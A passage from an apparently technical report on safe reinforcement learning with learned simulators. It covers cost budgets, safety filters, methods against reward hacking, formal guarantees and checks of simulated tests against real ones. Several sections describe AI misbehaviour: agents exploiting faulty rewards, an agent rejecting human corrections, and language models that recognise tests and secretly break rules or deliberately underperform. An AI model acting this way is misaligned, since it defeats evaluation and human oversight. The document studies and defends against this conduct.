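A policy trained this way keeps to its budget in the simulator, but can exceed it in reality if the simulator underestimates costs. Suppose the simulator again shows the worker stepping back after three steps instead of ten. The short route's simulated cost is then about 2.2, which fits a budget of 3, but its real cost is 7.3. SafeDreamer's planning version with a Lagrangian adjusts λ using the costs of real episodes, so real near misses would raise λ. The version that trains a policy adjusts λ using simulated costs,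 so λ would not reflect the excess real cost until new recordings corrected the simulator.

Developers can allow for simulator error by setting the limit on simulated cost below the limit on real cost. The simulation lemma applies to costs as well as rewards. If costs lie between 0 and 1, γ is 0.9 and the simulator's error is 0.001, the simulated total can be wrong by at most 0.9 × 0.001 × 10² = 0.09. A developer who wants to keep the real cost below 0.5 should therefore limit the simulated cost to 0.41.

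That calculation covers an effective horizon of ten steps, or one second of driving. At the warehouse robot's γ of 0.997, even the tightest general bound allows a gap of 83 for the same error, so no margin could protect a budget of 0.5. Bringing the margin back to 0.09 would require an error below one in a million.

As and colleagues replace this worst-case margin with an estimate of what is uncertain about the particular environment. Their method, ActSafe, keeps a set of simulators that are all plausible given the data, and requires the policy to stay within budget in the worst of them:

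max over plausible simulators f of J_C(π, f) ≤ b

The three warehouse simulators place the worker 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0 metres from the robot. Only the first puts the robot closer to the worker than the limit allows, but the rule uses that simulator's cost of 7.3, so it excludes the short route for any budget below 7.3.

Pessimism alone could limit the robot to the few behaviours it already has evidence for, so ActSafe begins with exploration. Among the policies that pass the cost test, it chooses the one that visits the situations where the simulators are most uncertain. The new data narrow the set of plausible simulators, so more policies pass the test. After a fixed number of episodes, ActSafe switches to the actual task.

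As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the real expected cost stays within the budget in every episode, even while the agent is still learning. The policy also ends up close to the best one reachable by expanding outwards from its safe starting point. The proof assumes that the environment responds smoothly to changes in state and action, that its randomness is Gaussian, that the cost function is known, that the developer has at least one safe policy, and that the uncertainty estimates are wide enough to include the real environment. These assumptions fit a pendulum much better than an environment with people in it, where a worker may or may not step aside.

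On a pendulum and a pole balanced on a cart, a version of the method that closely followed the theory incurred no cost during ten episodes of exploration. Without pessimism, the same method exceeded the cost limit but reached a higher reward afterwards.

The version for camera images uses several neural networks as its plausible simulators. It broke the limits far less often than LAMBDA and earned slightly less reward. But the agent can't learn what is safe from neural networks with random starting weights, so this version first collects 200,000 steps of data without enforcing the limits. At ten steps a second, that is more than five and a half hours of driving. As and colleagues suggest collecting these data under supervision, which is reasonable, but safety in the hardest period then depends on people rather than on the method.

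### Replacing unsafe actions

A budget shapes what the policy learns, but the trained policy may still propose a dangerous action. A shield, or safety filter, predicts where each proposed action would lead and, if the result looks unsafe, carries out a backup action instead. The filter doesn't depend on how the policy was trained, so one filter can check the actions of several policies, or even of a person operating the robot by remote control.

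*Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), by Alexander Goodall and Francesco Belardinelli, describes a shield that runs many short rollouts in a learned simulator before each action and counts how many break a safety rule. If the share is too high, a backup policy takes over. By a standard statistical bound, about 740 rollouts are enough to estimate the share to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. This bound covers only sampling error. If the simulator wrongly predicts that a worker will step back, running more rollouts won't correct the estimate.

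Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, trained a filter that looks further ahead without running long rollouts at every step. It works on the simulator's latent state, the compressed internal description that the simulator computes from camera images. People label recorded images as failures or not, and a classifier ℓ learns to give failures a negative number and everything else a positive one. A second network then learns a safety value V:

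V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max over actions a of V(z′)}

Here z is the current latent state and z′ is the simulator's prediction after action a. A state's value, V, is therefore set by the worst moment on the best course still open to the robot. If V is negative, the robot will fail whatever it does. The filter predicts the state that a proposed action would produce and allows the action if that state's V is above a small threshold. Otherwise it uses the action that leads to the highest V.

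The difference between ℓ and V matters because a violation can become unavoidable before it happens. Suppose the warehouse robot drives at 2 metres a second and needs 1 metre to stop. If it is 2.2 metres from a worker and heading straight for her, it hasn't yet broken the limit of 1.5 metres, but it can no longer stop before it does. A filter that waited for ℓ to turn negative would act only after the robot had broken the limit. One based on V would brake at 2.5 metres.

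In one experiment, a simulated robot arm had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them. The classifier flagged a failure only at step 28, when the neighbouring blocks had fallen, but V was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip. Across 50 trials, the filter reduced the share with a toppled block from 36% to 20% and raised the share of clean successes from 64% to 80%. A competing filter based on the estimated risk of a violation was hard to tune. With its stricter setting, the arm still toppled blocks in 22% of trials and left the task unfinished in 70%.

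Nakamura and colleagues also tested the filter on a real robot arm that picked up an open bag of Skittles. They deliberately trained one policy on demonstrations with a sealed bag, so it learned to lift the bag by the wrong end. Without the filter, it spilled Skittles in 11 of 15 attempts. With the filter, it spilled them in 4, and in 3 of those it dropped only one. A second, careful policy dropped one Skittle in 15 attempts with or without the filter, so the filter did not hinder it.

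The filter kept working when the bag was a different colour or the table had a black cloth on it. But it failed to prevent spills with two varieties of M&M's, which come in a stiffer, more papery bag. With one of them, it started to intervene too late. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the image encoder represented the new bags as similar, but the simulator could not predict how they would move. They also acknowledge that the method has no formal assurance, and that the simulator needs some recordings of failures to predict them. For the Skittles, they recorded 150 attempts that spilled sweets on the table, but it would be unacceptable to collect failures this way if they injured someone.

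### Filters for unfamiliar situations

A simulator can also make a filter overconfident by wrongly predicting a safe outcome. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example with a simulated car that must stay out of a purple area. The recordings never showed a car entering it. When the simulator had to predict such a drive, it showed the car jumping to a safe place elsewhere on the map, so the filter had no grounds for blocking the drive.

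UNISafe, the filter from Seo and colleagues, treats unfamiliar situations as failures. Several networks predict the next latent state, and if their predictions differ by more than a threshold, the filter counts the step as a failure and learns to steer away in advance. They set the threshold with conformal calibration, measuring the disagreement on recordings that the networks did not train on and picking a level that familiar recordings rarely exceed. This limits false alarms, but it doesn't guarantee that the filter will detect an unfamiliar situation, since no one has a representative sample of those.

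The filters were tested on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three, starting from 1,000 random positions.

| Filter | Success without failure | Failure | Task unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Unfamiliar situations only | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| UNISafe (both) | 72% | 20% | 8% |

The third filter trained only on successful attempts, so it had to treat every failure as unfamiliar. Training on recordings without failures again gave poor safety, though it was better than using no filter. UNISafe prevented about half of the failures, but it overrode the policy on 38% of steps, compared with 7% for the filter that covered only known failures. On a real arm that played Jenga, UNISafe knocked down the tower less often than that filter when both had to correct the same 50 recorded failures.

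As with the penalties for uncertainty, networks trained on the same recordings can make the same wrong prediction. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, showed this with a simulated car that reached a slippery patch and suddenly moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The predictions of UNISafe's networks still agreed, and the car hit an obstacle.

Cao and Bansal measure the simulator's recent error as the distance between the latent state it last predicted and the one then observed through the cameras. The filter places a ball around the next prediction, with a radius based on these errors, and evaluates the proposed action by the lowest V anywhere in the ball. On the slippery patch, the error jumped, the ball grew, and the car turned away in time.

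The radius is a quantile of past errors, chosen by a rule called adaptive conformal inference. In the experiments, the target was for at most 20% of errors to fall outside the ball. Each time an error falls outside, the rule subtracts 0.04 from the share of past errors allowed to exceed the radius, which makes the ball larger. Each time an error stays inside, the rule adds 0.01 to that share. The two adjustments balance when one error in five falls outside. This holds however the errors arise, even if they suddenly change, but only as an average over time. An upper limit on the radius keeps the filter from considering latent states that correspond to nothing real.

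A robot arm then had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, and the filters had to correct recorded attempts that would have missed. With delayed camera images, the new filter successfully corrected twice as many attempts as the best earlier one. UNISafe did well when the tomato was jerked out of the pan, an event its networks detected as unfamiliar. In a simulated task with a deliberately mismatched simulator, UNISafe had the fewest failures, but largely because it intervened so often that the arm stalled.

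The new filter can only react to an error after it occurs. In the warehouse, ordinary driving would quickly reveal that the floor is more slippery than the simulator predicts, but a mistake about how workers react would show up only when the robot was already near a worker.

### Details that the simulator discards

Simulators compress images into a latent state to make prediction easier, and a safety filter can also fail if that state leaves out information the filter needs. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) give an example in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, in which a simulated ball rolled through a maze with a randomly placed block. The block was visible in the images, but the simulator's latent state hardly changed when the block moved.

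If a push is safe with the block in one place and unsafe with it in another, and both cases have the same latent state, the filter has to make the same decision in both. It must either accept the collision or refuse the safe push. Mootz and colleagues measured this by grouping similar latent states and actions into cells. About 96% of safe pushes were in a cell that also contained an unsafe one. A filter that makes one decision per cell would have to refuse all of them to avoid every recorded collision. (The filters they actually tested could make finer distinctions.)

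They compared three filter designs. The first used a classifier trained on the simulator's latent state, and the second added the safety labels to the simulator's training. The third left the simulator unchanged and used a separate image encoder trained on the safety labels. They calibrated all three to accept about 2% of unsafe pushes.

| Source of the filter's input | Safe pushes refused | Unsafe pushes accepted, where the block was the danger | Goals reached |
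|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| Simulator trained with safety labels | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate encoder | 16% | 3% | 72% |

Without a filter, the ball also reached 72% of the goals, but it hit a wall in 37% of episodes and the block in 11%. The separate encoder cut these rates to 6% and 1%. The test covered only one small maze, but the encoder requires few extra resources and leaves the simulator and planner unchanged.

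The third column of the table is more worrying. The first filter met its 2% target because most dangers in the maze were walls, which it could infer from the ball's position, but its misses were concentrated on the one danger it could not detect. A warehouse filter could likewise accept only 2% of dangerous actions overall and still accept most of those that endanger a worker half hidden by a shelf. Developers should therefore calibrate and test a filter separately for each kind of danger. The guarantee also applies only to actions like those in the calibration data, which were random in this experiment, whereas a trained policy may propose the actions that the filter misjudges.

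### Testing an update before accepting it

Budgets and filters both take the costs and safety labels as given, and neither is designed to stop an agent from learning to exploit a faulty reward. An old idea in AI safety is to have the agent judge any change to itself by its current goals rather than by the goals it would have after the change. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) turned this idea into a working method, MCVL.

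MCVL tests each new piece of experience, consisting of a state, an action, the reward and the next state, before the agent learns from it. It makes two copies of the agent and trains both for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without. It then runs both resulting policies from the same starting states and scores them with

Ĵ = R̂₀ + γR̂₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹R̂ₙ₋₁ + γⁿQ̂

where each R̂ is the reward that the agent's current reward model predicts for a step, and Q̂ is its current estimate of the return after step n. Both stay frozen during the test. The agent accepts the experience if the copy that learned from it scores at least as high as the other. If not, it discards the experience and starts a new episode. To save time, it tests only experiences whose reward differs noticeably from the reward model's prediction.

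A small game illustrates the method. An agent steps on arrows that push a box up or down, and the intended goal is to push it up. The agent first practises in a version without faults. The full version has a cell at the bottom that wrongly gives a reward of +5, and an ordinary agent learns to press it repeatedly, which pushes the box down. When an MCVL agent first receives the +5, one of its copies learns to pursue it. The frozen reward model was not trained to predict +5 there, so that copy scores lower than the one that pushes the box up, and the agent discards the experience. In another version, the +5 is at the top and does not interfere with the goal. The agent accepts it, so the method does not reject every unexpected reward.

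Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL in four such gridworlds and three tasks with simulated robots. In one robot task, an arm could earn a one-time bonus of 50 by holding its tip in a small area for 15 frames. In another, a four-legged robot could earn a bonus by hitting the ground so hard that a sensor failed. Ordinary agents learned to exploit the faults. In all seven tasks, MCVL did about as well as an agent trained on the true reward, which MCVL was never given. On the robot tasks, MCVL took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long to train.

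For comparison, the researchers calculated whether any weight on a reference-policy penalty would make the best policy in the gridworlds score higher than both the original policy and the one that exploits the fault. In a game about collecting diamonds rather than rocks, no weight did so in any of ten runs, because a weight strong enough to suppress the exploit also suppressed the improvement. In a game where the supervisor was sometimes absent, a suitable weight often existed.

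### What the test of updates depends on

MCVL must start with experience that contains no exploits. It did no better than an ordinary agent in the box game without any practice in the fault-free version, but 300 steps of practice were enough in every run. Random movements were enough for the robot bodies because they almost never triggered the faults. For the other gridworlds, the researchers had to build a version without the fault, which a developer can do only for a fault that someone has already thought of.

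It also needs accurate scores. If Ĵ is always within ε of the true return, MCVL rejects any update that would lower the true return by more than 2ε, and accepts any that would raise it by at least 2ε. When the test rollouts use the true environment, ε is at most

ε_R(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) + γⁿε_Q

where ε_R is the largest error of the reward model in a single step and ε_Q is the largest error in the estimated return after the rollout. For the warehouse robot, with γ at 0.997 and a rollout that covers the 260 steps of the long route, the first term is about 181 times ε_R. With a deduction of 0.02, the long route is better than the short one by only 0.056. To be sure of rejecting an update that moves the robot to the short route, ε would have to be below 0.028, so the reward model could be wrong by no more than about 0.00015 per step, even with no error in the final estimate.

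The test usually works better than this suggests, because the same scoring errors affect both copies and partly cancel. But the guarantee covers one update at a time, so small losses could still add up.

Most of the experiments used the true environment for the test rollouts, which isn't possible for a robot that must not try out a dangerous policy. A learned simulator worked in the box game, but nobody has shown this for a more complex task. In one gridworld, the agent had to water tomatoes, and stepping on a bucket made all of them look watered. MCVL avoided the bucket only when the test used a simulator that tracked the real state of the tomatoes.

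The rule also protects any mistake already in the reward model. Suppose the judge model in the warehouse has scored the drive past the half-hidden worker at 0.9 and the long route at 0.8. A person then watches the clip and scores the drive at 0.2. A copy of the robot that learns from this correction switches to the long route, but the frozen reward model scores that route lower, so the robot rejects the correction. Opryshko and colleagues note that a badly calibrated start can entrench bad preferences. Developers who use such a rule should therefore apply human corrections directly, without letting the agent decide whether to accept them.

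### Proving that a limit holds

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes replacing such partial checks with a proof. The approach combines a world model (a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings), a formal specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks that the system meets the specification in that model. The safety filters above contain rough versions of all three (a learned simulator, a failure classifier and the value V), but each is a neural network that can be wrong.

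The main argument for the proposal is that a proof covers every situation the model allows. A test covers only some of the situations a robot could meet, and training tends to find the ones the test missed. Checking a proof is also mechanical, so people could accept one produced by an AI system they don't trust.

The proof holds only where the model is accurate. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) explains why good predictions aren't enough to establish safety. A car's world model may have learned that poor visibility goes together with more collisions, but an engineer has to know what happens to safety when visibility gets worse, a sensor degrades, or the car leaves the conditions in which it was validated. These are questions about causes and assumptions, and most current world models leave the assumptions implicit. If a learned video simulator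 shows the worker stepping back, it would be possible to prove that the short route is safe, whether or not a real worker would step back.

Proponents reply that the model doesn't have to predict exactly what will happen, as long as it includes everything that could. A cautious model could allow for the worker walking in any direction at up to 2 metres a second, rather than guess whether she will step back. The robot takes one second and 1 metre to stop, and in that second she could come 2 metres closer. To be sure of stopping before she is within 1.5 metres, it has to start braking when she is 4.5 metres away. If she stayed still, 2.5 metres would be enough. The proof then doesn't require a theory of how workers behave. Proponents also suggest monitoring the model's assumptions while the system runs, and switching to a safe fallback when an observation contradicts them.

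The reply is convincing for well-understood limits such as this one, but a robot that stops whenever someone is within 4.5 metres may hardly ever deliver anything in a busy aisle. The assumptions can also fail, for example if the worker runs, the floor is wet or the shelf hides her from the cameras, and monitoring may detect the failure too late. It is harder to see what a cautious model would look like for an agent that talks to customers, because almost any reply is possible and the specification would have to define what counts as a misleading answer.

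The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, launched a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI to develop this approach, with Dalrymple as its director. ARIA planned to have AI systems help experts write the models and specifications, and to try the results in areas such as energy networks, where engineers already have explicit models and numerical limits.

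## Testing whether simulated behaviour predicts real behaviour

Whatever limits they enforce, developers still have to test how the trained policy behaves before the robot works near people. They often use a learned simulator for this too, but a simulator that wrongly shows the worker stepping back will give misleading results in testing, as it did in training. So developers need to compare some simulated results with real ones before relying on simulated tests.

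### Rankings, rates and correlations

A simulator can rank policies correctly and still get their success rates wrong. For example, a simulator that halves every success rate ranks policies perfectly but gives 45% for a policy that really succeeds 90% of the time. A correct ranking is enough to choose between two versions of a policy, but a developer also needs accurate success rates to decide whether either version is good enough to use.

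Most studies report a correlation between simulated and real success rates. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the results follow a straight line, and the Spearman correlation compares only their order. Both would be 1 for a simulator that halves every success rate. A correlation can also be high just because some tasks are harder than others.

| Task | A, real | B, real | A, simulated | B, simulated |
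|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| Medium | 50% | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| Hard | 20% | 30% | 30% | 20% |

The simulator scores policy A above policy B on every task, although B is actually better on all of them. The Pearson correlation over the six results is still 0.92, because the simulator correctly predicts which tasks are hard. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) reports correlations over 51 combinations of policy and task, and for each of its three policies separately. The correlations for individual policies show how well a simulator predicts task difficulty. A developer has to compare policies on the same task to learn whether the simulator ranks them correctly.

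### Robot policies in video simulators

WoVR+, an October 2026 extension of *WoVR*, has one of the highest reported correlations between simulated and real results (Pearson 0.97, Spearman 0.94). Its simulator predicts the views of three cameras, one on the robot's head and one on each wrist. WoVR+ tested two policies for each of three tasks, running each policy 120 times in the simulator and 120 times on the real robot. Each simulated attempt started from the first images of a real one.

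With six results and no ties, a Spearman correlation of 0.94 means the simulator put exactly one neighbouring pair in the wrong order. This is strong agreement, but with so few results, the true Pearson correlation could plausibly be as low as 0.74 by the usual approximation. Some of the agreement may also reflect differences in difficulty between the three tasks.

Simulated success rates can correlate with real ones and still be wrong, as some were on a longer task. The robot had to pack a phone in four stages, which took about 700 steps, or 70 seconds. When the simulator generated the whole attempt, it increasingly overestimated how often the robot completed the later stages. In a replayed example, objects drifted and disappeared. Starting each stage from recorded images gave more accurate estimates.

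A developer who tests the stages separately can multiply their success rates to get the overall rate. On the real robot, the original policy completed the four stages in 100%, 50%, 70% and 86% of the attempts that reached them, for an overall rate of 30%. The calculation assumes that each stage starts from much the same conditions as in the recordings. If a retrained policy leaves the phone at an odd angle, a lid-closing test that starts from recordings of a neatly placed phone will overestimate the success rate.

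In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) tested an early version of a simulator now called WorldGym. GPT-4o judged success from the generated video, and the LIBERO physics simulator supplied the true success rates. The main policy, OpenVLA, had produced some of the learned simulator's training data. The researchers also added random noise to OpenVLA's actions to create policies that behaved in unfamiliar ways.

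| Policy | True success | Simulated success |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, average over four task sets | 67% | 42% |
| OpenVLA with slight noise | 9% | 50% |
| OpenVLA with moderate noise | 6% | 28% |
| OpenVLA with strong noise | 0% | 12% |

Quevedo and colleagues point out that the simulator ranked the three noisy policies correctly. It also correctly ranked the four task sets by how well the original policy did on them. But across the two experiments, the simulator scored the slightly noisy policy above the original, even though the original actually succeeded about seven times as often. The 50% figure has an uncertainty of 15 points, so the reversal could be chance, but the simulator clearly failed to reproduce the real gap of almost 60 points.

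The researchers suggest that this happens because the simulator is more likely to invent successes when the actions are unfamiliar. GPT-4o seems a less likely cause, since it rarely marked failed attempts as successes in real recordings. The later paper, *WorldGym*, reports a high correlation between simulated and real-world success for several VLA policies. A third-party summary, PaperNotes' *WorldGym*, gives the correlation as 0.78, which would leave about 40% of the variation in real success rates unexplained.

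*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) reports the largest of these comparisons with real robots, with more than 1,600 real trials on a two-armed robot. The simulator was Google's video model Veo 2, fine-tuned on robot recordings. Eight versions of a policy attempted five tasks in 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Each simulated attempt lasted eight seconds, and people judged the videos. The simulated results ranked the policies accurately, but success rates were lower in simulation than on the real robot.

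The team then tested conditions that differed from the training data. They used an image editor to add a coloured cloth as a background, a soft toy, or an unfamiliar object to handle to the first frame, then rebuilt each edited scene with real items. For the best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that the soft toys would lower the success rate least, the cloth more, and the unfamiliar object most. The simulated success rates were again too low, but their correlation with the real rates was 0.86, across only a handful of conditions.

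The videos also helped explain the failures. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the robot reached for a familiar banana. A developer could respond by collecting more recordings with unfamiliar objects.

Developers can't safely treat simulated success rates as a minimum, even though the rates were too low here and for the original OpenVLA policy. WorldGym's noisy policies show that the simulator can also overestimate the success of an unfamiliar policy. One simulator's accuracy is weak evidence of another's. In experiments with seven simulators and over 324,000 rollouts, *GigaWorld-1* (2026) found that reliability depended on the training data, the way the simulator represents actions, and its memory. A developer who refits a simulator should therefore repeat the comparison with real trials.

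### Looking for dangerous behaviour

The Gemini Robotics Team also used the simulator to search for unsafe behaviour. They generated scenes that contained a hazard and an ambiguous request, and used a Gemini model to keep only those where safety depended on both the image and the request. In one scene, the request was "Quick, grab the red block!" and a person's hand was near the block. The simulated robot touched the hand as it reached for the block. In another, it closed a laptop while a pair of scissors was still on the keyboard.

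The team rebuilt these scenes with props, and the real robot behaved the same way. This is good evidence that a simulator can find real dangers before anyone gets hurt. Even a simulator that predicts success rates inaccurately is useful for this purpose if some of its warnings are right.

A lack of warnings from the simulator is much weaker evidence of safety than a warning is of danger. The published replications cover dangers that the simulator found, so they can't show how many it missed. To measure that, a developer would have to run real trials in scenes where the simulated robot behaved safely. The simulator also has trouble with contact between objects, especially small ones, and in one video an object spontaneously appeared while the gripper was handling another. Its eight-second videos would also cover less than half the time the warehouse robot needs for the short route.

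### Environments played by language models

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) measured how accurately language models predict the results of an agent's actions in software. The test used 400 actions from 167 small software environments, such as a fund management system. For each action, the model received all the data stored beforehand, the action and the code that carries it out, and had to predict the message the agent would get and every change to the stored data. The researchers ran the code to get the right answers.

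A hundred of the actions changed nothing because they either failed or only looked something up. The other 300 changed between one and twelve items. The table shows how often seven leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, predicted the new data exactly.

| Items changed | Correct predictions, worst to best model |
|---|---|
| None | 99–100% |
| 1 | 36–72% |
| 2 | 8–28% |
| 3 | 24–36% |
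| 5 | 0–4% |
| 7–12 | 4–28% |

Across all 300 actions that changed something, the models were right 10% to 23% of the time, or 19% to 25% with reasoning switched on. Accuracy partly recovers at seven or more changes, mostly because of repetitive updates such as blocking ten consecutive dates in a calendar.

The test is strict, since a single wrong item makes a prediction count as wrong. Some items are also impossible to predict, such as a timestamp that the program takes from the clock, but such items explain only part of the result. GPT-5.4 correctly predicted 48 of the 250 actions with three or more changes (19%). Counting every failure that involved an unpredictable item as a success would raise its score only to about 42%.

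Other mistakes could not be excused in this way. Four models rejected a set of valid wildlife sightings for invented reasons, such as 38.75 being an impossible latitude. Liu and colleagues also trained a small model for this purpose. It outperformed all seven large models overall, but was still right only 2% of the time when five items changed.

The message to the agent was often correct even when the data were wrong. For four of the models, the message was correct in 50% to 64% of the failures with three or more changes. An agent can therefore read that it has updated a reservation while the simulated record contains something else, and anyone who checks only the conversation will miss the error.

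This matters because many human criteria, such as never cancelling a booking without the customer's consent, concern changes. Suppose an agent cancels an outbound flight, and the real system automatically cancels the return flight too. If the simulator leaves out this side effect, the test will not reveal the harm. Overall accuracy can be high even when the simulator gets most changes wrong. If 90% of the actions in a test only look things up, a simulator that is right about every lookup but only 23% of changes still scores about 92%.

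EnvSimBench tests single steps with complete information, so simulators that must track a long conversation may do worse. Simia's simulator, for instance, had neither the code nor a full record of the data. Agents trained in it still learned useful skills, which suggests that agents can learn despite many such errors. The errors matter more in tests, because a missing change may be the violation the developer is looking for. When the software is available, it makes sense to run the real database and simulate only the customer, as LOGIGEN does.

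### Why a good correlation can fail after training

Suppose that the real success rates of a group of policies have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and that the simulator's errors are unrelated to them and have a standard deviation of 5 points. The correlation between simulated and real rates is then

20 / √(20² + 5²) ≈ 0.97

which is the same as for WoVR+. It describes how large the simulator's errors are for these particular policies.

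Training in the simulator then produces a policy that wasn't in the group. Its real success rate might fall by 5 points while it exploits a simulator error that adds 15 points to its simulated rate, for a net simulated gain of 10 points. The earlier correlation doesn't predict this, because none of the original policies behaved this way. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, makes the same point about simulators tuned on familiar policies.

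One of Ariq and Ahmad's cheetah policies went wrong in this way, although their simulator had ordered nearly all pairs of policies correctly.

Training in a simulator with a high correlation can also improve real performance. WoVR+ presents its correlation as a check to make before reinforcement learning. After training in the simulator, its policy succeeded in 67 of 120 real trials across six tasks, compared with 47 before. On the phone-packing task, success rose from 6 to 15 of 20 trials. These trials are better evidence about the final policy than the correlation is, because they tested that policy.

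### Tests that training has not touched

A developer can keep a second simulator for testing and never train in it. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026) compares learned simulators this way. It trains a policy in each one, scores the policy in a conventional simulator and separately evaluates transfer to a physical robot. In LOGIGEN's experiment, a problem that was not visible with the first simulated customer became visible with a second.

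The second simulator should also be trained on different recordings, or it may share the first one's errors. The second simulator stops being an independent check if the developer keeps choosing whichever policy scores best in it, because this favours policies that benefit from its errors too.

Real trials are most informative where the simulated score rose most during training, because the optimizer's curse makes errors more common among the largest gains. In the warehouse, the developer could test the robot's new behaviour under supervision, starting with the situations in which its simulated score improved most. If the biggest gain came from switching to the short route, the first trials would be on that route, with a mannequin in place of the worker.

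To find out whether real workers step back, the developer could look at footage of people near slow, supervised robots.

Real trials don't have to take much human labour. *World-Gymnast* (2026) describes policies trained in WorldGym and then tested on AutoEval, a set of real robot arms. After each attempt, a separate policy puts the objects back for the next one. This works for closing a drawer, but a test involving near misses with a person still needs someone to watch.

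People should also review samples of both simulated and real rollouts. Random samples show how often the judge model is wrong, and the highest-scoring rollouts are a good place to look for exploitation. World-Gymnast takes the majority of five verdicts from its judge on each rollout, which corrects occasional errors but not errors that affect every verdict. HaWMPO used human labels on simulated clips to check its reliability scores, and such labels can help reveal the errors that majority voting misses.

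The simulated and real tests must also use the same definition of a violation. Zou notes that simulators, runtime monitors and safety arguments may each contain a different idea of acceptable risk. If the simulator measures 1.5 metres from the centre of the robot and the real monitor measures from its edge, the results won't match even when both work perfectly.

### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose the robot passes workers 300 times in real trials and never comes too close. If its true violation rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. At a rate of 1%, the chance is about 4.9%, so a developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. When trials produce no violations, the 95% upper limit on the rate is close to 3 divided by the number of trials.

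| Independent trials without a violation | Upper limit on the violation rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A limit of 1% is not very reassuring, because it allows ten violations a day if the warehouse's robots pass workers 1,000 times a day. A single violation in the 300 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

The calculation requires independent trials under the conditions in which the robot will work. If the developer runs ten trials in each of 30 places, and the robot's behaviour depends entirely on the place, the 300 trials count as only 30 independent ones, and the limit rises to 9.5%. Trials aimed at suspicious behaviour don't count towards the 300, because they are deliberately unrepresentative. The calculation also assumes that observers notice every violation. If they notice only half, the limit doubles to about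 2%.

The developer must also choose the policy before the test. Suppose a team tests up to 20 versions, stopping when one completes 300 trials without a violation. If every version has a true violation rate of 1% and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 63%. The team should then retest that version with new trials.

Simulated trials are much cheaper, so a developer might run 300,000 of them instead. If none contains a violation, the rate in the simulator is below about 0.001%. But the real rate also includes violations that the simulator misses:

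real rate ≤ simulated rate + rate of missed violations

To estimate the second term, the developer needs paired trials, in which the policy faces the same starting situation in the simulator and in the real world. If 300 random pairs contain no missed violation, the second term could still be as high as 1%, and so could the real rate. Running more simulations can't lower this limit. Simulated trials are better used to find situations worth testing in the real world, as in the search for hazards with Veo.

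### Agents that recognise a test

All these calculations assume that the agent behaves the same way in the test as it will at work. This is doubtful for language models. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The score is the chance of rating a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so guessing gives 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Both did better on transcripts of agents carrying out tasks than on ordinary chats.

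Recognising a test is a problem only if it changes what the model does, and there is evidence that it can. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya et al., 2025) measured how often models secretly broke rules or deliberately underperformed. Training against this behaviour reduced the rate for OpenAI's o3 from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often mentioned in their written reasoning that they might be in a test. This awareness itself reduced the secret misbehaviour, and a lack of awareness increased it. The trained model may therefore behave worse in real use than the 0.4% rate suggests.

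The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from deployment.

A test with no violations can be misleading if the agent behaves even modestly better in tests than in real use. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 5% of real cases, but recognises 90% of tests and never breaks the rule in those. Its violation rate in tests is then 0.5%, and it has a 22% chance of getting through 300 trials without a violation. If it recognised no tests, the chance would be about one in five million.

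Environments simulated by language models may be especially easy for agents to recognise as simulations. The errors in EnvSimBench would give an agent clues, such as a record that stays the same after an update or a valid request that fails for a strange reason. Training can make the problem worse, because an agent penalised only in simulated environments can learn to follow the rules only where it sees signs of simulation. None of the experiments above tested this directly, but it could plausibly let drift go undetected in simulated tests.

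A developer can check whether an agent behaves differently in simulation by giving it matched simulated and real cases, while blocking any harmful action before it takes effect. If the agent breaks a rule in 15 of 300 real cases but only one of 300 simulated ones, the simulated test is misleading, whatever the reason. The agent's written reasoning can also suggest that it suspected a test, but an agent may suspect one without writing that down.

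These findings concern language models, and the robot studies above do not show that a VLA policy recognises tests. A robot policy can behave differently in generated video just because the images look different. It could learn to drive carefully only when it sees the slight blur of simulated footage, without representing anything like a test. The paired trials would expose this too, because the robot would keep its distance from the simulated worker but drive too close to the mannequin.
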